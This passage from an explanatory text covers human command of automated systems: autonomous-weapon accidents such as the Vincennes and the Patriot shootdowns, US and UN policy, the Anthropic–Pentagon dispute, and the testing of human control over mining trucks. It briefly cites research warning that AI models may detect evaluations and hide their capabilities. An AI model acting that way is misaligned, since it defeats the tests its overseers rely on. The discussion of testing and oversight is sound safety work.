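The mine can avoid much of the dispute by loosening the coupling between its trucks, keeping them far enough apart that any of them can stop without endangering the next. A surveyor can then use the handset freely while the controller keeps charge of restarts. Coupling is harder to loosen in a chemical plant, so Perrow's pessimism is more justified there. Perez, too, treats failed stops as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems and wants the law to prepare for them. On a haul road, the equivalent preparation is a bank of loose earth beside the ramp that can catch a truck nobody managed to stop.

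## Keeping command of autonomous weapons

Anyone at the mine may stop a truck, because a needless stop rarely hurts anybody. Such a simple rule does not work for weapons. Neither firing nor holding fire is reliably safe for an air-defence battery, because firing could destroy an airliner and holding fire could let a missile through.

### What changes when harm is the purpose

A truck's sensors only have to detect that something is in the way. A weapon must hit some things and spare others, so its sensors or crew also have to identify an object and determine whether the law of war permits attacking it.

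An enemy will try to make it difficult to keep command of autonomous weapons. Unlike dust in a mine, an opposing army can adapt to precautions. It can disguise a missile launcher as a lorry, put out decoys or break into the software. Good test results are therefore a weaker guide to performance in battle, because the enemy will look for conditions that the engineers never tested. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, from 2012, listed enemy cyberattacks and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure.

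An autonomous mining truck stops when it misses its heartbeat signal. If an armed drone abandoned its mission whenever it lost radio contact, an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. But if it kept choosing targets, its operator could no longer intervene. One compromise is to let the drone finish an attack that a person has already approved, or fly home, but not pick a new target.

Holding fire has its own victims. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire at it. Suppose an approaching aircraft is either an attacker that would kill 37 sailors or an airliner with 290 people aboard. By the rule used earlier for machines that overrule people, and counting every life equally, the captain should fire only if the chance of an attack is above

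290 ÷ (290 + 37) ≈ 89%

A captain who thinks mainly of his own crew will fire at a much lower figure.

### Approval, veto and limits set before launch

US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People can still command such a weapon, but at different moments.

| Arrangement | Example | How command can fail |
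|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | The Patriot air-defence system in semi-automatic mode | The person approves a wrong identification |
| The weapon fires unless a person vetoes it | Patriot in automatic mode | The person notices the error too late, or the veto does not arrive |
| A person sets the kind of target, the area and the time before launch | Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them | The situation changes after launch |

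Requiring a person to approve each attack gives them the most control in theory, but it takes time that a defender may not have. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds. If the interceptor needs 12 of those seconds, the crew has eight to identify the target and decide whether to fire. Under a veto system, the weapon can fire within that time unless someone stops it, even if nobody responds.

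Limits set before launch don't require anyone to react quickly, but the commander has to predict what the weapon will encounter. This is reasonable for a short flight over open sea and much harder for a long one over a town.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

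The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported to one another.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing through about 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identity code | One that civil aircraft use | A military one, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

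The military code probably came from another aircraft. According to Fogarty, an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Somebody then called the airliner an F-14, and some of the crew then seem to have interpreted the data to fit that label. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment". A sailor checked the list of airline flights but missed this one, which had left 27 minutes late.

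The displays made the error easier to make. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to read its height from a small display, remember it and compare it with the next reading. Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School pointed to another possible cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft that was descending, so some of the reports may have been accurate but about the wrong aircraft.

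The captain, Will Rogers, had the authority to fire or hold fire and about 3 minutes 40 seconds to decide after he learned of the possible threat. An officer warned him that the aircraft might be commercial. The ship also radioed warnings, but sent most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Rogers held his fire for a while, then made the decision himself, relying on what his crew told him and without an accurate view of the aircraft.

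Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from Aegis. This is a fair argument for trusting instruments over a frightened crew, but it does not show that an automatic system would not have shot down the airliner. Aegis measured the plane's height and speed correctly but did not identify who was on board, and a system set to fire at hostile aircraft would have used the label the crew had given the plane.

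### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft, and its crews did not catch the errors in time. On 23 March, a US battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado on its way home, killing both men aboard. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was diving at them and had only seconds to question this.

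The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had an incomplete picture of the airspace. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have corrected itself as the Tornado's flight path changed.

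Ten days later Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the accident in *Army of None* (2018). After the first accident, the unit kept its launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a human decision. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The same kind of mode confusion nearly killed the two operators in Western Australia.

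A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also pointed out how rarely the enemy appeared. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Suppose the system mistakes only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. That produces about four false missiles against nine real ones:

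4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would then be friendly aircraft, even though the system classifies 99.99% of sorties correctly. A crew that knew this would hesitate over a lone "missile" with no launch report.

### Hawley's analysis of the crews

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since its early years, investigated the crews' part in the accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes much the same problem as Bainbridge did, with crews left to do whatever the engineers had not automated. The Army trained them in fixed drills, as if an automated system needed less expertise. Prewar tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some aircraft, but crews did not learn enough about this weakness to allow for it. Hawley considers Patriot in effect fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained, whatever mode it is set to.

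His diagnosis fits the experiments on overtrust, but it is based on accident records and long experience. It doesn't rest on a comparison of well-trained and poorly trained crews, so we can't tell from it how many of these accidents better training would have prevented. Even an expert could have struggled with only a few seconds to decide and no link to headquarters. Training might have helped most before the alarm, by making crews more cautious about using automatic mode when so many friendly aircraft were overhead.

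Human approval is a strong safeguard only if the human has evidence the machine lacks. Suppose a weapon misidentifies one target in 100. A crew with its own radio reports might catch nine in ten of those errors, leaving one wrongful attack per 1,000 targets, while a crew that sees only the machine's label might catch one in 20, leaving nearly ten. The crew of the *Vincennes* had contrary evidence from the ship's instruments and from an officer, but it did not change the decision.

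### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, the people who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war, and the weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

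The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" can mean approving each attack for one weapon and setting limits before launch for another. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but several kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. An autonomous weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further instructions.

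The flexibility is sensible, since a rule that suits a ship's missile defence would be reckless for a drone over a city. But it also makes the policy hard to test. A Patriot crew with eight seconds to decide exercises some judgment, but an inspector cannot tell from the phrase whether it is enough.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition works better for software that sorts intelligence reports than for a missile, because nobody can correct an attack after the missile has hit.

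The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public report of a new directive, so the 2023 wording appears to remain in force. Gallego (2026), a US senator, had warned the defence secretary that a rushed revision might shorten testing or restrict operators' judgment. People disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions.

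Other parts of US policy have moved faster. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes current practice as a human starting each action, and foresees a shift to AI starting the action while a human monitors it. The human could then veto an action but would no longer have to approve it first. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts can be true, because the doctrine's passage about AI starting actions concerns the future.

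Congress, however, may turn the "appropriate levels" requirement into law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite alone. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would do this, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Day-to-day practice is less orderly than these documents suggest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.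 Not all of the projects were weapons and some were at an early stage, so the survey shows weak supervision of AI projects but does not show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons usually ask for "meaningful human control" instead. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the term to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group, and write that it still has no agreed definition. The United States objects that the term is subjective and ambiguous, though its own term, "appropriate", is open to the same complaint.

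The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea precise in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines:

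- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. If a school bus drives into the target area, the attack stops.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in the design or use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

A weapon could meet both conditions without anyone approving each attack, and an operator's approval of every attack would not guarantee that it met either one.

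The Tornado shootdown fails tracking, because Patriot classified the aircraft by its flight path and did not respond to the most important fact, that it was an ally. It also does badly on tracing, because the crew made the decision without understanding a weakness in the software that others knew about. The *Vincennes* case fails tracking for a different reason: the correct facts were in the system, but the decision was not based on them. Tracing is easier to establish there, because the captain was experienced and knew what his missiles would do.

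This account is more useful for explaining what went wrong than for certifying a weapon in advance. Engineers cannot list every moral reason that should stop an attack, and reasonable people disagree about some of them. Tracing is easier to check because an inspector can ask who is responsible for a weapon and question that person about its known errors.

### The Red Cross's limits on targets, area and duration

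The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed rules for human control of autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Its 2021 position would let the rest attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles. Users would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present, and be able to supervise them and switch them off.

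The limits on area and duration greatly reduce the number of vehicles the weapon is likely to misidentify. Suppose vehicles that resemble the target enter an area at a rate of one per 100 square kilometres per hour, and the weapon mistakes one in 100 of them for the target.

| Search | Lookalikes encountered | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 12 hours | 12 | 0.12 |
| 4 km² for 30 minutes | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

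The smaller search is 600 times safer with the same software. The commander can also look at 4 square kilometres just before launch and expect the information to stay accurate for half an hour.

These rules work better for weapons that attack ships or radars than for weapons used in towns, where a military vehicle may be parked beside a block of flats. They also depend on the weapon being able to determine its position. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation, so the weapon needs a second way to locate the boundary, and a rule to break off the attack if the two methods give different results.

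### The treaty debate

The best reason for a treaty is that no army can safely slow down alone. If one side's weapons wait for human approval and the other side's do not, the first may lose, so each side has a reason to remove its own people from the decision. The Pentagon's revised doctrine gives the same reason, saying that rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". A shared rule could relieve this pressure. States set a precedent in 1995, when they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

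The hardest problem for a treaty is checking compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update that outsiders cannot see could remove a drone's need for human approval before each attack. States that complied would then be at a disadvantage against those that cheated. Opponents also argue that the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, and that some automated weapons may turn out to be more accurate than tired or frightened people. A badly drafted treaty could also ban the systems that protect ships from missiles.

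That last objection applies to a rule requiring human approval for every attack, but hardly at all to the ICRC's proposal, which allows a ship to defend itself automatically against missiles. The *Vincennes* incident gives the accuracy argument some support, but the Tornado incident gives it none. Better drafting would not solve the verification problem. A treaty would have to rely largely on armies policing themselves, as much of the law of war does, with investigations after suspicious attacks. Even so, a clear ban on autonomous weapons that target people would give officers and engineers a firm reason to refuse to build or use them.

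Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have joined. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Before the convention's November conference in Geneva, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting the negotiations.

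The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. On 21 November, after all-night talks, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding.

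UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, complains in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had again settled for talking while the weapons "enable atrocities". The experts must now produce a text, which is some progress, but the countries that blocked a binding commitment in 2026 can block one again in 2028. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as others did to ban landmines in 1997, though this would leave out the main military powers.

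### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies the software may also want a say in how an army uses it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating a $200 million contract with Anthropic, the US developer of the AI model Claude, and wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to let it be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI models are not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not constrain military action.

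When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government applied the label under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), she called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless" and treated it as retaliation against a critic. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the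 majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The Pentagon has a point about who gives the orders. A commander who relies on a weapon needs to know that its supplier cannot disable it during a battle, and the June memorandum directs agencies to make sure of this. Anthropic's objection, however, was about whether the machine could carry out orders reliably, and neither ruling settled that question.

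## Testing whether people are in command

Only tests can show whether people can stop a machine in practice, though courts can decide who may give it orders. A typical acceptance test covers just the machine. At a mine, for example, an engineer presses a stop button on a quiet morning and measures how far a truck rolls. This doesn't show whether a controller with three calls waiting, or a contractor who fears a reprimand, would stop the truck in time.

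### A test for each condition of command

To be in command, people must see what is happening, have enough time, have a working means of acting and have a recognised right to use it. Each of these four conditions can become a test. The figures below are illustrative.

| Question | Method | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller state what the trucks are doing? | Blank the map at a random moment and ask for each truck's position, mode and next move | Correct answers | Every truck's mode correct in 59 trials |
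| Can the controller intervene in time? | Make a simulated truck report fading brakes, without warning the controller | Time from the report to the stop command | Under 60 seconds in all 59 trials |
| Does the stop work when the main computer has failed? | Freeze the navigation computer of a loaded truck at 40 km/h in a closed area, then press the handset | Distance to a standstill | Under 40 metres in all 300 trials |
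| Do people stop a truck without permission? | Stage a danger near someone with a handset who does not know it is a drill | Whether they press the button before calling anyone, and what happens to them later | They press first in all 59 trials, and nobody suffers for it in the next three months |

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed the blank-screen method in the 1980s to test pilots. Critics point out that it partly tests memory, because a controller who can't recall a truck's mode fails the question even if a glance at the screen would have shown it. The mine can repeat the questions with the map visible and allow three seconds for each answer.

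The second test uses the slowest response instead of the average. In the third, the truck may take half a second to register the stop command, during which it travels about 6 metres. It then travels 31 metres while braking, so the 40-metre limit leaves a margin of only about 3 metres.

Passing the four tests separately is not enough. If each condition holds in 95% of emergencies, and they fail independently, all four hold together in only 81%:

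0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

The mine therefore also needs drills in which one person has to notice a danger, decide what to do and stop a real truck.

### Drills with deliberate faults

In an unannounced stop drill at a mine, a trainer sends an autonomous truck towards a dummy in a closed area and watches whether the person nearby uses their handset to stop it. A second trainer holds another handset and stops the truck if nobody reacts. If the mine runs the drill on the first Monday of every month, people will be alert on those Mondays. They can't predict the drill if the mine decides by a random draw before each shift, with a one-in-twenty chance of holding one.

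An engineer tests how the trucks respond to losing the radio link by switching off the transmitter while they are working in an area without people. Each truck should start braking within half a second, unless it is allowed to clear a junction at walking pace first. The engineer then switches the transmitter back on. The mine fails the drill if any truck moves before the controller orders a restart, even if all the trucks stopped on time.

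It is easier to stage many requests at once in a simulator. For example, dust might stop all of a controller's trucks, leaving one across a junction, while a fire crew telephones. The controller should answer the fire crew within 30 seconds and attend to the blocked junction within three minutes. The trainer should then add trucks one at a time until the controller fails, because the number added shows how much spare capacity the control room has.

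To test how a controller handles a disagreement, the shift boss agrees beforehand to play a part. He tells the controller to restart truck 12 while a surveyor's stop is still in force. The truck would not act on the order, but a controller who tries to send it fails the drill. In another version, the controller wants to stop a truck and the boss objects. These drills deceive staff, so the mine should tell everyone that they happen during the year and explain each one within minutes. A controller who suspects that the boss is acting will find it easier to refuse, so the mine should also check how real disagreements ended.

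Trainers can add a frozen map or a wrong status symbol to any of these drills. The main danger is that somebody mistakes a real emergency for an exercise, so everyone treats every alarm as real, as in the monthly stop practice.

### How an announced drill flatters the result

Before an announced drill, people charge their handsets, postpone other work and put the best controller on shift. They also know that something is about to go wrong, which removes the hardest part of the task. The airline pilots had the same advantage in the emergencies they expected, and they handled those well but unexpected ones less well.

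Suppose a controller notices 99% of faults when alert and 80% when distracted, and is distracted a third of the time. An announced drill finds only the alert controller and measures 99%. The true figure is lower:

⅔ × 0.99 + ⅓ × 0.80 ≈ 0.93

The controller misses about 7% of faults in ordinary work, seven times the rate in the announced drill. Repeating the drill 1,000 times would give a more precise estimate of the drill rate, but not of the rate in ordinary work.

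Some AI models may also behave differently during tests. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may hide what it can do. It is about advanced AI models in general, and there is no evidence here that a truck's steering network does this. But a truck can do better on a test track if its network trained there, so the mine should test it on roads that were not in its training data.

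### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate at 95% confidence, the mine needs enough clean tests to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small failure rates, *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
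| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Passing 300 stop tests without a failure therefore supports only a failure rate below about 1%. It also does little to distinguish good systems from mediocre ones. A stop that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 300 tests 97% of the time, but one that fails once in 1,000 uses would still pass them all 74% of the time. The test of 50 mode changes that the mine set after its hazard analysis would support only an error rate below about 6%, even if it produced no errors.

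Showing that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than 100 days without a break, and a single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 47,000. Driverless cars need even more testing. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

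The calculation assumes the tests are independent, but real tests are often run with the same truck, on the same road, on the same afternoon. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten trucks 30 times each. If the danger is a wiring mistake that only some trucks have, those 300 runs count as only ten tests. If none of the ten trucks shows the fault, the manufacturer can claim only that fewer than about 26% of the trucks it builds have it.

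### Evidence to fill the gap

Some parts of the stopping system are much easier to test separately. A machine on a bench can switch a safety relay 30,000 times in a few days. That test would not reveal a fault in the relay's connection to the truck, so the mine still needs the 300 tests on whole trucks.

Engineers can also combine test results with knowledge of the design. If two stop channels each pass 300 tests, each probably fails in less than 1% of uses. With the shared failures assumed earlier, both fail in at most about six uses in 10,000. That is a much lower rate than 300 tests alone can show, but it relies on an estimate of how many failures the channels share.

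Simulations can cover thousands of cases with wet roads and worn brakes. They are evidence about real trucks only if their predictions match real stops, so the mine should use them to predict the stopping distance for several loads and slopes before measuring it.

Normal operation provides the most tests. If 20 trucks each make five protective stops a day, the mine records 30,000 stops in 300 days. These stops test the brakes but not the handset's radio link, and they happen only once the trucks are working. The mine should therefore start at low speed with people kept off the roads, and relax those limits as the record grows. If the brakes or the software that controls them change, the earlier stops become weaker evidence.

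A mine can't run enough drills to show that people fail less than once in 10,000 times. If 40 people carry handsets and each takes part in one drill every three months, the mine runs 160 drills a year and would need about 187 years to reach the required 30,000. It therefore has to design the roads and protective stops so that nobody's life depends on a person being that reliable.

### Building and attacking a safety case

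A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain required safety cases from offshore operators after Lord Cullen recommended them in his report on Piper Alpha. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence supports each one. Part of the mine's case might look like this.

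| Claim | Evidence | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone near a truck can stop it | 300 clean handset tests | Do visitors carry handsets, and were any of the tests on wet clay? |
| The stop works if the main computer fails | Wiring diagrams and tests with a frozen computer | Do the computer and the radio receiver share a battery? |
| People use the stop without asking | 59 clean drills | Did contractors take part, or only permanent staff? |
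| A stopped truck stays stopped | Radio drills and restart rules | What happens if someone deletes a nearby vehicle from the control system? |

If an attack succeeds, the mine should change the truck, gather more evidence or revise the claim. For example, if nobody tested the handset on wet clay, the mine can run those tests, or limit the claim to dry roads and park the trucks when it rains.

A bad safety case can hide a danger. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, apparently after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and wrote that a competent one would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the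 work as paperwork.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them, so engineers should look for ways in which it is unsafe. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Her description of human behaviour is persuasive, but abandoning the written argument would make its gaps harder for outsiders to find. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep it in a shorter form, which he called a "risk case". At the mine, somebody who did not write the case should look for flaws in it and have the power to keep the trucks parked. A surveyor and a mechanic should take part, as in the hazard analysis.

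### The UN rules for automated driving

Safety cases are central to new UN rules for driverless road vehicles. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two main texts. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to another agreement, which includes the United States and lets each country decide how much to put into its own law.

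New global rules for driverless vehicles require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system and use credible tests to show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. It must also record safety data and keep monitoring the vehicles in service. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

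The rules give no number for "unreasonable". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, explains that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. One of its general requirements is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This flexibility lets one set of rules cover both a motorway lorry and a city taxi, but two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same vehicle.

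The guidance on testing people is also loose. According to document summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, draft guidance asks manufacturers to test a range of likely users, not only engineers, and encourages them to justify the number of participants with calculations. For tests of how a vehicle falls back to a safe condition, however, the drafters removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size.

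Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to do so. UN News had expected the regulation to take effect in about a month, which was too early.

The UN working group left remote assistance for later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal which counted 19 references to remote activities in the draft regulation and found that it defined only one of them, "remote termination". In October 2026 Britain suggested separating four activities:

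- disabling the automated driving system from a distance until someone lifts the order
- observing a fleet
- giving a car information while it drives itself
- driving it remotely

Later summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) report that Britain also raised possible requirements for what a car should do when expected remote help does not arrive, as happened in San Francisco. The next working group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

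That group will also have to settle how a car hands control to a driver. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety organisation have proposed that a handover should count as complete only when the driver is in a position to use the controls and has responded appropriately. If that doesn't happen in time, the car would bring itself to a safer condition. The mine's procedure for handing over a truck relies on the same idea. Britain has found that Regulation No. 185 gives no specific assessment for some of its requirements, so a manufacturer and an inspector have to agree on a test.

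### The European rules on machines and AI

The mine's haul trucks are not road vehicles, so in the European Union they would come under the Machinery Regulation. This regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Its rule for autonomous mobile machines requires that a remote supervisor get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and an alert when it needs intervention. The supervisor may remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its work area, directly or through a camera. The rule does not set how many machines one person may supervise, so it does less to ensure that supervisors have time to act than that they can see the machine and control it.

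Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the four conditions. It requires the designers of a high-risk AI system to enable people to understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. The article sets no response time or success rate. It also does not apply to autonomous weapons, because the Act excludes military systems.

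Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. The table's AI Act dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and its machinery date comes from EUROGIP.

| What the duty covers | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, for example in recruitment or education | 2 December 2027 |
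| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI inside machinery | The European Commission must add the requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

Machinery has its own row because the amendments moved it to a different part of the AI Act. Only a few articles apply directly to products in that part, and Article 14 is not one of them, according to the official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP says this reorganises the duties without dropping them, but adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until those requirements are in place, a truck manufacturer has to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements without harmonised standards for AI under that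 regulation. It may use standards written for the AI Act instead.

The amendments also let EU countries allow real-world tests of such machines before they go on sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. These tests may be used to check whether the machines comply with Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14. A mine that hosted such a test could make its unannounced drills part of the test.

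### Warning signs in service

A test shows only how the mine was working that day. Afterwards, sensors get dirty, experienced staff leave and people find shortcuts. Safety engineers therefore track leading indicators, such as near misses, as well as lagging ones, such as injuries, which they can count only after the harm has happened.

Leading indicators are useful only if they precede accidents. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study that tested two of them against recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes on the road. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Predicting which mine will have an accident next year is harder, so the signs below rest more on accident reports and reasoning than on statistics.

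| Sign | What the mine counts | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed interlocks | Wired-up switches and disabled sensors found in random inspections | The protection makes a routine job too slow | Restore it at once, then change the job |
| Rising nuisance stops | Stops with no danger present, per month | A failing sensor or a software update | Investigate at 30 if the usual number is 20 |
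| Late interventions | Seconds left when the controller acted | Too many trucks, or overtrust | Give each controller fewer trucks |
| Unexplained resets | Restarts with no recorded cause | Staff are clearing faults they don't understand | Keep the truck parked until an engineer finds the cause |

The threshold is set at 30 so that random variation rarely reaches it. If nuisance stops are random and average 20 a month, 30 or more will occur in about one month in 46. A fall in stops can also be a warning. If handset stops drop from five a month to none, the roads may have become safer, or people may have given up pressing the button.

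Late interventions are easy to miss because they still prevent accidents. Suppose a mine's controllers used to stop trucks with 20 seconds to spare and now stop them with 8. The accident record is still clean, but the mine has lost more than half its safety margin.

Unexplained resets deserve the quickest response. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. It often paused with obscure error messages, and its operators had learned to press a key to continue. In Texas in March 1986, it displayed "Malfunction 54" while treating a man whom the operator could neither see nor hear, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed the key and the machine gave him a second overdose, and he died about five months later.

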